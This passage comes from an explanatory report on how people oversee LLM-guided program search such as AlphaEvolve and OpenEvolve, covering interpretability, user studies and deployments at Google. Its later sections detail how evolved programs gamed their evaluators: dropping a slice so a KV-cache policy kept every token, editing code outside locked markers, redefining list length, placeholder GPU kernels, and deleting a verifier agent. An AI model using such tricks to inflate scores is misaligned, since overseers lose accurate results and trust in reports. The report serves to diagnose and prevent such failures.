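Mathematicians can benefit from program search without reading the code. Search-mode programs are hard to interpret, but one construction they found, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, inspired a second paper by Tao. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), Tao says that AlphaEvolve lets mathematicians quickly test a proposed inequality for counterexamples, which improves their intuition and helps them find proofs.

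### From a long program back to an idea

Reading the code helped most clearly with a problem about permutations. All the orderings of n objects form a network in which two orderings are joined whenever swapping two objects turns one into the other. The network contains hypercubes, the higher-dimensional relatives of the square and the cube, and Ellenberg and colleagues wanted to know how large they can be. They searched for pairs of permutations with a large "d-invariant", a quantity that equals the dimension of the hypercube in the cases that turned out to matter. Their own best pairs had d-invariants of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

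The mathematicians began with FunSearch and a small model, spending about $10 in total. One program evolved for n = 11 scored 17 there, but only 13 at n = 13. A further run fixed this by changing one line, so that a list started at n // 4 instead of n // 3, where // means division rounded down. Each expression equals 3 at the size it was evolved for. The mathematicians tried different starting points by hand and found that 3 seemed best at every size. With that edit, the program appeared to reach 2n − 5 for all n. Nobody could repair a list of permutations this way, and it would be very hard to do with a neural network.

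They then switched to AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode, where every size n from 10 to 50 counted towards the score and the prompt urged the model to find a general construction. After several hours the scores still grew in proportion to n, but by the next morning they grew faster than that. The run had evaluated 3,000 to 5,000 programs, and the model calls would have cost about $70 at public prices.

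The winning program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained a simulated annealing routine, a form of random search, that the mathematicians believe almost never ran. It also searched a large class of recursive constructions and always ended up with the same one. Once the mathematicians had isolated the useful part, they found a simple description for the case where n is a power of 2. With the objects numbered from 0 in binary, the first permutation reverses the digits of each number, so for n = 8 it sends 1 (001) to 4 (100). The second reverses the digits and then flips each one, so it sends 1 to 3 (011).

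The resulting hypercube has dimension (n/2) log₂ n. For n = 16 that is 32, compared with 28 for the earlier construction, and for n = 1,024 it is 5,120, compared with 2,044. The mathematicians proved that this formula holds whenever n is a power of 2 and that no hypercube can have more than twice this dimension. They also learned that the permutations in the hypercube were already known in an unrelated field, numerical integration by random sampling.

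They had already found the pair for n = 8 themselves, but noticed the pattern in its binary digits only when they had a program that worked for any number of digits. This is the best evidence that people can learn something from a program that they do not learn from its output, since the same experts had seen both.

Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, calls this step "decompiling" the Python program. Programmers use the word for recovering source code from machine instructions. Geordie Williamson, one of the five mathematicians, uses it for getting from source code to an idea that a person can hold in mind, which took them several days. The essay also warns that mathematicians increasingly have proofs without understanding them, such as a computer-generated proof from a decade ago that takes up 200 terabytes, and that stronger AI systems will produce more of these.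 In the permutation problem, understanding came first and led to the proof, whereas Google's systems could supply the proof for the three-dimensional Kakeya problem without it.

Ellenberg and colleagues point out that their case combined a large improvement, an interpretable program and a result that holds for infinitely many sizes. They doubt that this was a coincidence and say that small improvements on well-studied problems are typically hard to interpret. Their explanation fits the bin-packing rule c14. It also suggests that overseers should expect little help from reading the code when a search improves a mature system by only a fraction of a percent. But their case is one striking success, reported by the specialists who achieved it, so it cannot show how often such readings succeed.

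The mathematicians also had an easier job than an overseer would have. They could ignore the annealing routine because their theorem did not depend on it. Someone about to deploy the program would have to ask when that routine might run and what it would do.

Reading the winning program also gave an incomplete picture of the search. The mathematicians found in the logs that earlier programs had already computed the digit-reversing permutations. Those programs did badly at sizes that are not powers of 2, so they scored poorly and contributed nothing to the winner. The idea reappeared later in a program that also handled the other sizes. The search would have rewarded the idea the first time if the scoring function had given credit for the best result at any smaller size, which would have been mathematically valid.

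### Code with no rule in it

Some evolved programs contain nothing to decompile. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve to fit as many ones as possible into a grid of zeros and ones, without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine intersections. They established the exact maximum for three grid sizes, for less than $30 each. The maximum for an 11 × 21 grid, for example, is 116.

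The seven published programs cover the three new results and four known ones. Two do little more than print a finished grid. A reader can learn something from two others, which use a circulant pattern, in which each row is a shifted copy of the one before. The remaining three start from a grid, change it at random and repair it.

The two programs that print a grid are very easy to read, but they are no more informative than the grid itself. The usual comparison between a program and a raw solution doesn't apply, because each program contains the raw solution. Bhan and colleagues ran a separate search for each grid size, so a program's score didn't improve if it also worked at other sizes. The permutation search averaged each program's score over 41 sizes, and storing an answer for every size would have been far more cumbersome than writing a rule. Testing many cases therefore guards against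 overfitting and also makes the code more likely to contain a readable rule.

### Models of how people and machines play

Program search can also produce models of behaviour. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to describe how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. Their human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played 300-round games against bots with patterns that an attentive player could exploit. They had four language models play the same 15 bots, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

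Each evolved program predicts a player's next move. It takes both players' last moves and the reward, updates a stored state and outputs a probability for each of rock, paper and scissors. A program can use at most ten adjustable numbers, which an optimiser fits to the data. AlphaEvolve scored the programs on how well they predicted moves in games not used for the fitting, and on their simplicity.

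To measure simplicity, the researchers used Halstead effort, a formula from software engineering that estimates how much work it takes to understand a program. It depends on the number of operators, such as plus signs and function calls, and operands, such as variables and constants:

V = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂)

D = (η₁/2) · (N₂/η₂)

E = D · V

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands. V is the program's volume, D its difficulty and E the effort. The packing rule "value divided by weight" has one operator and two operands, which gives an effort of about 2.4. Google's scheduling rule, −(c + m + m/c + c/m), uses three distinct operators a total of six times and two variables three times each. Its effort is about 125 if the brackets aren't counted.

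Halstead effort measures readability at best. Replacing every variable name in a program with a meaningless one would not change the score. The formula also does not measure whether a step makes sense for the problem, which was the difficulty with c14's use of neighbouring bins.

A search that scores programs on both accuracy and simplicity ends with a range of programs, called the Pareto frontier, on which any gain in accuracy means a loss of simplicity. Wang and colleagues found that many programs on the frontier predicted almost equally well but differed widely in complexity. They therefore studied the simplest one whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333. This procedure looks for a simple rule from the start, whereas Herrmann and Pallez had to work out for themselves that a simple packing rule could match an obscure one.

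The best-scoring programs predicted moves clearly better than a model the researchers had adapted from behavioural game theory. They matched a recurrent neural network on data from people and from GPT OSS 120B, and outperformed it on data from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. So, at least for this simple game, using readable code did not reduce accuracy.

All the simplest good programs learn a value for each move and keep a record of the opponent's habits, but the records differ. The program for people uses three numbers to track how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models use a 3 × 3 table of what the opponent plays after each of its own moves. GPT-5.1's program uses a 27-entry table based on the previous two moves. These differences fit the game results, in which Gemini and GPT-5.1 won more often than people and found the bots' patterns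 sooner. GPT OSS 120B, whose program also has a three-number record, played worse than people.

Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about the players and do not claim to have found what happens inside them. That caution is right, and the prompt is a further reason for it, because it told the proposing model to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and draw on the scientific literature. Value learning and opponent models are standard ideas in that literature, so their repeated appearance in the programs may partly reflect the proposing model's training data. The researchers also found that the program evolved for human players predicts the language models' moves less well than programs evolved for those models, and that those programs predict human moves less well than the human one does. This is good evidence that people and models play differently, but weaker evidence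 that the difference lies in the size of a table.

The code does support testable predictions. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked fairly well, scoring 0.462 instead of 0.491. The human program's score would probably fall further. One line of its code counts a round as a win only if the reward is exactly 0.3 (three points scaled down), as a loss only if it is exactly −0.1, and as a tie otherwise. With payoffs ten times as large, the program would treat every round as a tie unless someone rescaled the rewards first.

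### When the program trains a neural network

In the rock-paper-scissors programs, the rule is in the code and the ten fitted numbers only adjust it. Most of these numbers have descriptive names, such as a learning rate or a bias towards repeating a move. The recurrent network used for comparison is also a program, with short, conventional code to define and train it. But what it learned about the players is in hundreds of unnamed weights, and reading the training code does not explain them.

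Williamson's essay describes the same gap in language models. The mathematics of a transformer, the type of network they use, is simple enough to outline in a few pages. It is mostly linear algebra, and training adjusts the parameters to make the text in the training data more probable. Yet researchers are far from understanding what happens inside a large transformer after training. One of Williamson's examples is a small transformer that other researchers trained to add whole numbers modulo 113. They analysed the trained network and found that it added using a Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into waves. Someone who read only the training code would have learned that the task was addition but would have had no reason to expect the network to use a Fourier transform.

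Program search can produce code that trains neural networks as easily as any other code, because the evaluator can run each candidate and score the network it trains. AlphaEvolve's program for matrix multiplication similarly uses numerical optimisation to find the numbers that make up a procedure. Those numbers are hard to interpret, but this does little harm because anyone can confirm by algebra that the procedure multiplies matrices correctly. No such test exists for a network that sorts messages into safe and dangerous. An overseer could follow every line of the evolved program that trained the network and still not know which messages it would let through.

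## How mathematicians and engineers oversee real runs

The mathematicians who solved the permutation problem needed several days to get an idea from one winning program. A run of AlphaEvolve can also last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines each, so nobody can study them all that closely. People who use program search have to choose what to examine, and they seldom choose to read the code.

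The fullest account of how people oversee real runs is *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind's own staff. The researchers gave 11 mathematics faculty members and senior researchers from universities in the United States and Europe an AlphaEvolve interface for three months. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. In a 45-minute introduction, the team helped each participant formulate a first problem. Participants could then run whatever they liked, and they started more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks of use, logged the experiments, and studied messages in a shared channel where participants could ask the developers for help.

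### What the mathematicians looked at

On the first day, users checked several times that the scores were still changing, because a flat line usually meant that something had broken. After that, they checked daily or every few days. They often used the shape of the score curve to decide whether to continue. One user knew that a score near −0.5 would be interesting, and could see that the run was getting closer to it but would probably never reach it.

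Apart from the curve, they relied most on the constructions and on pictures of them. The interface also shows a family tree of the programs, and a language model can write a short summary of any program. Bäuerle and colleagues call these summaries vague, but say they helped users decide whether to look at a program more closely.

This is a sensible way to work when the goal is a construction that a short test can confirm. It helps less with a question one participant raised, whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy", because a picture can't settle that. Some participants did read code closely, since the permutation result is one of the papers from the study. They seem to have used other evidence to decide which results were worth the effort, then read those programs.

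Mathematicians and engineers put much of their effort into the scoring. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat slices) as possible. A plain count of hyperplanes didn't show whether the search was getting closer to a solution, so the mathematician asked for partial scores. But rewarding a program for cutting most of the edges was risky, because a solution that cuts 99% of them may look nothing like one that cuts them all. The developers suggested a heavy penalty for each missed edge, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions and still favour complete ones.

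An AI assistant used a description in ordinary language to write the seed program, the evaluator and the code that draws the pictures, so participants did not have to write these themselves. One participant said they would never have got anywhere if they had needed to write the code, and another had only just learned that they could edit it by hand. The assistant sometimes broke the rest of the evaluator when a user asked it to change one function.

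A mathematician may have read neither the candidate programs nor the evaluator, the code that scores them. The evaluator is easier to trust because it is usually simple, stays fixed during the run and can be tested on known examples beforehand. The interface has a test stage for this, and participants used it heavily, but programs that scored well by exploiting flaws in the evaluator remained common.

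The researchers published no count of how often anyone opened a program, and they had no comparison group that worked with the code alone. Their participants had generous computing budgets and direct access to the developers, which most users lack. The people who built the interface also chose which remarks to quote, and they had reason to want its pictures and summaries to look useful. They concede that they have limited evidence that these aids work. Still, the main observation is easy to believe, because spending one minute on each of 10,000 programs would take about four working weeks.

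### Google's own deployments

Engineers who use an evolved program have more reason to care how it works. Novikov and colleagues describe four cases at Google. Two involve kernels, the low-level routines that do the heavy arithmetic on AI chips, and one involves the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip.

| Use | What AlphaEvolve rewrote | Gain | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | Rule that ranks machines for a waiting job | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Simulator; recent workloads kept out of the search |
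| Training Gemini | Rule that splits a matrix multiplication into blocks | Kernel 23% faster; training time 1% shorter | Timing on real chips; half of the input shapes kept for testing |
| TPU design | Description of an arithmetic circuit | Unnecessary bits removed; no figure given | Formal design checks; review by the chip's designers |
| FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models | Code that a compiler had generated | Kernel 32% faster; surrounding steps 15% faster | Comparison with the original on random inputs; review by human experts |

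In the first two cases, the surrounding software limits what a bad program could do, whether or not anyone reads the code. Borg, the system that assigns jobs in Google's data centres, first finds the machines that can run a job, and the evolved rule only ranks those. A poor rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it. Similarly, the rule for splitting up a matrix multiplication affects how long the calculation takes but not the answer.

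Scheduling is the only one of the four cases in which Google says it preferred code to a learned policy, and readability was among its reasons. The claim of readability holds up well for this rule, because anyone with a calculator can predict its choices. Suppose a job would take 30% of the free processor capacity and 30% of the free memory on one machine, and 10% and 20% on another. The formula scores the machines −2.6 and −2.8, and the higher score wins, so the job goes to the first machine even though the second has more room. Since the formula uses only fractions, measuring memory in different units doesn't affect its choices, whereas a change of units altered the choices of the packing rule c14.

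Engineers cannot tell from the formula how much capacity the rule will save. Google learned that from the simulator and confirmed it with measurements after the rule went live. According to Novikov and colleagues, the rule had been in production for more than a year by the public announcement in May 2025.

AlphaEvolve wrote its change to the chip in Verilog, the language hardware engineers use, so the designers could review it as they would a colleague's edit. Novikov and colleagues say that this fosters trust. The change was small, and the software that turns Verilog into circuits found the same saving independently.

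The FlashAttention code was at the other extreme, the kind of code that compilers produce for their own use and people look at mainly when debugging. Yet this is the case in which human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. They had to answer a precise question, whether the new code computed the same thing as the old, and did not need to explain why it was faster.

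Google has said less about how it checked later uses. In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had improved how Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, cutting the amount it writes for each request by 20%. They also quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. They describe no checks for either, though mistakes in chips are so expensive that the designers must have tested the circuit thoroughly. If it was as counterintuitive as Dean says, those tests probably gave more assurance than anyone's first reading of the design.

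### Evolved code and a neural network in the same compiler

Google's compilers allow a more direct comparison with a learned policy. A compiler often has to decide whether to inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. Google already used a neural network to make this choice when it wanted small programs. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve write a C++ rule for the same job. Across more than ten production programs, the evolved rule reduced size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the network. The network was about two years old, so this is roughly a tie.

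Chen and colleagues prefer code largely because engineers must do a lot of work to build a neural network into a compiler, and must repeat it for each new kind of decision. Engineers can ship and maintain an evolved rule like any other part of the compiler. As with scheduling, a separate check protects correctness, since the compiler confirms that an inlining is legal before it consults the rule.

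The evolved rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the compiler's handwritten one, and its main idea is easy to state. If a program calls a function only once, inlining it removes both the call and the separate copy of the function, so the program shrinks. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the line count, because they don't know whether a rule that had to optimize for speed as well as size, as the handwritten one does, would stay so short.

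The rule evolved for register allocation, in which the compiler decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, was even simpler. It gave every value the same priority and came within 0.15% of an intricate handwritten rule. An engineer can read it quickly and learn that the elaborate priorities added very little on this workload.

Short code can also be uninformative. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same method to decide where the pieces of a large program should sit in memory. The result was mostly a new sorting order and new values for three constants. One constant, the longest sequence of code blocks that the optimiser may split, went from 0 to 213. The new layout improved the performance of Clang, a widely used compiler, by 1.6%. The same settings worked on two database programs but brought no gain on Google's Search software. A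 tuning program then found other values for Search, including 53 in place of 213, which brought a gain of 0.23%.

The number 213 is easy to read, but the engineers couldn't have told from it that the settings would not help Search. They found out by running a benchmark. Testing similarly showed that c14 was weak on unfamiliar data.

Google's customers may not have testing resources comparable to Google's. When Google first offered the system to selected customers, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) described the customer's evaluator as the "ground truth". Google's own engineers were more cautious, testing the scheduling rule on new workloads after the search had finished and continuing to measure it once it was in use.

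### Tools for following a run

Even experienced programmers can find a run hard to follow. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight software engineers and graduate students who could all read code well, four of them with more than five years of competitive programming. Each explored a finished run of about 50 programs in the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, one of the open-source systems. They felt overwhelmed, and one complained that none of the information helped them understand what was going on. Two said the most helpful item was the short description a language model had written for each edit. A computer scientist on the research team routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

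The researchers then built EvoMaestro, which draws the run as a circular tree and highlights any program whose score beats its parent's by at least 15%. A chat assistant explains programs and attaches notes to particular lines. Users can also suggest an idea for the next edit, merge two programs or ban one from further use.

Twelve people tried both interfaces for 25 minutes each. One task was to plan a drone's route and the other to assign computing jobs to servers. Afterwards they gave ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

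| Rating | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the run (mean, higher is better) | 6.20 | 4.65 |
| Usability (mean, higher is better) | 6.31 | 4.61 |
| Workload (median, lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Own success at the task (median, lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Users clearly preferred EvoMaestro, and rated the chat assistant highest of all its features. It is uncertain whether they understood the run better, because these ratings are their own opinions and they thought they had done equally well with both tools. In one exercise, users had to find programs that exploited weaknesses in the evaluator. An overseer needs to do exactly this, but Liang and colleagues don't report how many users got it right. Three of the twelve users had also taken part in the interviews that shaped the design.

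In a longer demonstration, the computer scientist from the team spent about 16 hours over seven days on a network-routing problem, without writing any code. After 92 programs, an AI-written overview described how the best ones limited their attempts to save time, which made him wonder whether they were using all the time allowed. The recorded run times showed that the slowest test had taken 20 of the 50 seconds permitted. He told the system to keep searching until just before the limit, and the best score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. By the end of the week it was 45,800. There was no unsteered run for comparison, so his contribution is hard to measure. But he used the summary well, as a source of questions he could answer from measurements.

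EvoMaestro's display also includes a map that relies on AI-written text in a less obvious way. The map places similar programs close together, but by default it computes similarity from the language model's description of each edit and the reasoning behind it, without using the code. A wrong description can therefore put a program near others it doesn't resemble. Users can switch to a map based on the code, but they would first need a reason to doubt the descriptions.

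### Explanations from a second model

Tools like these put a second language model between the overseer and the code, and the overseer can't read either model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the second model's explanations may be "plausible yet incorrect". The bin-packing rule from Evolution of Heuristics already contained one such explanation, a comment that described a bonus as a penalty.

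*EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025) evolves rules for scheduling factory jobs by genetic programming, an older technique that recombines and alters formulas at random. ChatGPT supplies starting formulas and explains the rules in ordinary language. In six tests with a single goal, EvoSpeak did significantly better than plain genetic programming in three and about as well in the others. Xu and colleagues tested the rules thoroughly, but they did not measure the accuracy of the explanations or test them on users.

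One of the rules in their sample explanation, written here with single letters, is

max(T, P) · (min(max(R, N + T), max(T, P)) + W + T) · max(min(max(Q, T), W), P)

T is transport time, P the processing time of the current operation and N the typical processing time of the next one. R is the number of operations the job still needs, W the amount of work in the queue and Q the number of operations in it. ChatGPT's explanation presented the formula as an example of scheduling by slack and due dates that used "slack and transport times". Slack is the time a job can spare before it is late. The formula uses transport time but neither slack nor a due date, although both were available to the search. A factory manager who relied on the explanation would expect the rule to prioritize jobs that were running late, but nothing in the formula identifies those jobs.

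*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) describes a way to measure such errors. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise a program, changed the program's behaviour slightly, and checked whether a new summary reflected the change. Accuracy was 76.5% for single functions and 17.3% for multi-threaded systems, which run several sequences of instructions at once. In a further test on 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs, accuracy was 49.3%. GPT-4 often described what the code appeared to be meant to do instead of what it did.

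GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much better at working with code, so the percentages are probably too pessimistic now. The type of error still matters in program search, where most candidates are edited versions of earlier programs. A summary of the earlier program's purpose may sound right for an edited version that no longer serves that purpose.

*Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2025) cites more favourable evidence, in which modern models accurately captured the intent of code. But a model could be very good at that and still miss a change in behaviour. An overseer most needs a summary when code doesn't do what it was intended to do, and that is when a summary of intent is most misleading. Having the model that proposed a program also write the summary could make this worse, since a misunderstanding that led to a faulty program might also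 shape the explanation.

Readable code makes these mistakes easier to catch. A reader can see that slack is missing from the factory rule without understanding the rule. EvoMaestro's notes on individual lines also help, because a reader can compare each claim with the line it refers to. But this only helps if people check, and neither Bäuerle and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report how often users checked an explanation against the code.

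## Reported cases of programs gaming their evaluators

A score can rise without real progress. A mathematician in the user study by Bäuerle and colleagues said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Such cheating predates language models and has long been common in systems that evolve programs or train them by reinforcement learning.

A search can produce programs that game the evaluator without any intent to cheat. If a mistake in one candidate raises the score, later candidates build on it as they would on a real improvement. Anyone repairing the evaluator needs to know which part of it failed. The reported cases involve six kinds of failure, and the exercise of packing a 10-kilogram case, where the best legitimate score is 67, can illustrate them all.

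| What failed | How it could happen in the packing exercise |
|---|---|
| An output rule that nobody enforced | The evaluator adds up the values without weighing the case. A program packs all five items and scores 117. |
| An approximation in place of the true condition | The evaluator tests only this one set of items. A program picks C, D and E by name and scores 67, but can't pack anything else. |
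| An error counted as success | A candidate that crashes inherits its parent's score. |
| Evaluator code left open to editing | A program changes the recorded weight of B from 8 to 0, packs B, C, D and E, and scores 107. |
| Noise mistaken for progress | The evaluator draws new items for each candidate, and one program gets an unusually valuable set. |
| A weak model used as judge | A language model grades the packing, and a program prints a note praising its own choice. |

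### A compression program that compressed nothing

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of such a failure in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. They used OpenEvolve to look for ways to save memory in language models. When a model processes a prompt, it stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token (a word or piece of a word). It uses this store, called the KV cache, each time it generates a new token. For a long prompt, the cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. A program can save memory by discarding most of the cache, but it has to keep the tokens the model will need.

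Each candidate has two functions. One scores every token for importance, and the other returns the positions of the tokens to keep. The evaluator then tests the model on parts of RULER, a set of 13 tasks such as finding particular facts in a long text. The candidate's overall score is

0.25·S₁ + 0.75·S₂

where S₁ is the model's result on a small first sample of RULER and S₂ its result on a second sample. Nothing in this formula depends on how many tokens the program kept.

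Poudel and colleagues ran four searches of 500 proposals each from the same simple starting program. On the full benchmark, the winning programs were supposed to discard 88% of the cache. Two of them scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its whole cache and about 70 for the best existing method tested. The 0.1-point loss was suspiciously small, so the researchers checked which tokens the two programs had kept. Both had kept every token, although the limit for a 4,096-token prompt was about 490.

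The code showed why. The selection function should have ended with this expression, in which k is the number of tokens to keep:

np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]

The argpartition function rearranges the positions so that the k highest-scoring ones come last. The ending [-k:], known as a slice, then cuts off everything before them. Suppose five tokens have importance 3, 9, 1, 7 and 5, and k is 2. Counting positions from 0, argpartition might return 2, 0, 4, 3, 1. The slice leaves 3 and 1, which are the positions of the tokens with importance 7 and 9. In both winning programs, the proposing model had dropped the slice:

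np.argpartition(scores, -k)

This returns all five positions. The surrounding code treated the returned positions as the tokens to keep, so it kept the entire cache.

With the slice restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The second score is worse than that of any existing method tested, and the bug may explain how such a program ranked first in its run. If a program keeps everything, its importance scores don't affect its result, so the search cannot select for good scoring functions.

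Poudel and colleagues repaired the evaluator by adding rules about the output. A program that selects individual tokens must return exactly the permitted number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the prompt. Programs that keep tokens in blocks can't meet an exact count because they round to whole blocks. Their list of positions must instead be non-empty, contain no repeats or impossible positions, and have the same length for every prompt in a batch. The evaluator applies the rules at every stage and rejects any violation as invalid output, however well the model performs. A list of every position in the prompt would still satisfy all the rules for blocks, so preventing this depends on the code that decides how many blocks to keep.

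Anyone who knew argpartition and looked at that line would have spotted the missing slice. But the slice is only five characters long and belongs in a routine part of the program, while a reader would naturally study the importance formula. The researchers found the cause in the code only after they became suspicious of the score and inspected the tokens. Readable code then made the diagnosis quick and certain.

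### The same slice, in code marked as locked

For later runs, Poudel and colleagues allowed the proposing model to edit only the importance formula. They put the selection function outside the EVOLVE-BLOCK markers and explained in comments that the markers protected the code around the formula. In one run of 1,500 proposals, the leading program at proposal 1,073 scored 90.7 on the second sample, close to the 91.2 of the researchers' own best rule, which they had reached by redesigning the search several times. By proposal 1,264 a new leader had scored 95.6, again matching the score without compression. The proposing model had rewritten the selection function and dropped the same slice.

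OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, though the researchers had assumed it did. Its standard prompt never mentioned them, and the code that applied the model's edits accepted changes anywhere in the file. Earlier in the same run, another edit had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5. The exact-length rule evidently wasn't in force during this run, because it would have caught the program at proposal 1,264.

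Besides inflating a number, this failure led the search to discard the program that was leading at proposal 1,073 in favour of one that did nothing. The discarded program combined the same three measures of importance as the researchers' best rule, although the search had started from a quite different formula. Poudel and colleagues were able to report it as their result only because they had looked back through the run.

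They recommend naming the locked region in the prompt and rejecting any edit that touches it. They also suggest using a stronger proposing model, which would be more likely to stay within a limit that nothing enforces, but this doesn't replace the first measure. Reading the code would not have been a dependable safeguard either, because a reviewer who trusted the markers would have read the formula between them and found nothing wrong. A computer can instantly compare the locked lines with the original, and nobody has to understand them.

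### A list with its own idea of length

A mathematician who used AlphaEvolve told Bäuerle and colleagues that it had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". A Python program can define its own kind of list and set the number that the built-in length function returns for it. If an evaluator rewards constructions with few elements, a list of 100 elements that returns a length of 5 will score very well.

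AlphaEvolve can't modify the user's evaluation function. In this case the evaluator's code stayed the same, but one of its basic operations returned a number set by the candidate program. Bäuerle and colleagues had already seen programs get undeserved high scores by returning unexpected types of output. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only plain numbers and ordinary lists, or by counting the elements itself.

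Someone reading the code would probably have noticed this trick, since a mathematical program rarely has a reason to redefine length. But participants mostly relied on scores and pictures.

Something very similar happened when researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to write kernels for graphics processors (GPUs). *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels that returned a placeholder object without calculating the answer. They looked fast because the timer stopped before the calculation began. The repaired evaluator accepts only an ordinary tensor, the standard type for arrays of numbers, and not a customised version of one. It also checks that the result occupies memory. An equivalent rule requiring ordinary lists would have stopped the mathematician's program.

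### When the evaluator measures something close to the goal

Many mathematical conditions apply at infinitely many points, and an evaluator can test only some of them. Georgiev and colleagues list this as one cause of what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, and give positivity as an example. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them.

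The very first problem they tried went wrong in a related way. They wanted a function f that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, for every shift t from 0 to 1. For non-negative functions, the quantity to maximise is

min₀≤ₜ≤₁ ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx / (∫ f(x) dx)²

The best known function gives about 0.37, and the proven upper bound is 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The search always eventually found a highly irregular function for which errors in these estimates pushed the score above the bound.

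The proven limit makes such an error easy to recognise. Reading the formula would have helped less, because good functions can also be irregular. Some of AlphaEvolve's genuine records in related problems are so irregular that they are hard to plot. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with fixed step widths. A computer can calculate a step function's integrals from finite sums, without sampling. The researchers used this approach for the related problems and improved several published bounds.

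Approximate scoring is safe if someone later confirms that the result holds without the approximation. To find out how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the same team accepted arrangements whose total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰, then used a mathematical result to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. In a problem about overlapping triangles, they checked the areas with a second, independent method.

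Test inputs are also an approximation, because they stand in for all the inputs a program will meet. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for writing GPU kernels. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), some of its kernels gave correct answers on the benchmark's inputs but silently failed on others they should have handled. When a follow-up study excluded the flawed tasks, the overall speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, so more than three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. *Kernel Contracts* recommends testing every kernel on input shapes that the search never used. Reading the code is less reliable here, because engineers often write a fast path for common shapes. A reader who saw one would still have to test the code that handles other shapes.

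Sometimes the evaluator measures the wrong thing altogether. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that research on computer systems suits program search because its results are easy to verify. One of their own experiments shows the limits of that claim. They used OpenEvolve to improve a team of language-model agents that write software together, and scored each version of the team by

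1/(1 + F)

where F is the number of failures in coordination, memory, verification and so on. Separately, they measured how often the team produced working software. The original team succeeded 40% of the time, and two searches raised this to 47% and 53%. A third search was also free to change the number and types of agents. It removed the agent that verified the others' work, and success fell to 30%.

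A team without a verifier could have no verification failures, so deleting the verifier could raise the team's score. If a team had three failures, two of them in verification, the deletion would raise its score from 0.25 to 0.5. Cheng and colleagues concluded that users should be careful about which parts of a program they let the search change. Such care would have prevented this deletion, but the scoring formula was the deeper problem because it gave no credit for working software. In another search, for code that detects failures in such teams, some candidates got high scores by skipping a required stage. The researchers advise combining several measures and adding tests designed to expose shortcuts.

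The original program had only about 400 lines, and anyone who knew it and read the new version would have noticed that the verifier agent was gone.

### Lucky scores in the search for Gemini classifiers

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve on a safety problem. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set out to build a low-compute classifier that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. They used probes, small models that take Gemini's internal activity as input. Gemini produces this activity anyway when it processes a prompt, so a probe adds very little computation.

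The researchers gave AlphaEvolve the code for a standard probe, and it generated and scored about 2,500 designs. They estimate that the search closed about half the gap in test error between the standard design and the best possible probe. On their main measure, a weighted average over nine kinds of data, the error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%. The largest improvement was on very long prompts, where the standard probe missed 88% of attacks and the final evolved probe missed 5%.

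The researchers studied two of the evolved programs, one from fairly early in the run and one from the end. Both use the strongest signal anywhere in a prompt instead of an average, an idea the researchers also developed themselves. A short harmful passage then still counts, however much harmless text surrounds it. An expert can find this idea in the code and see why it helps.

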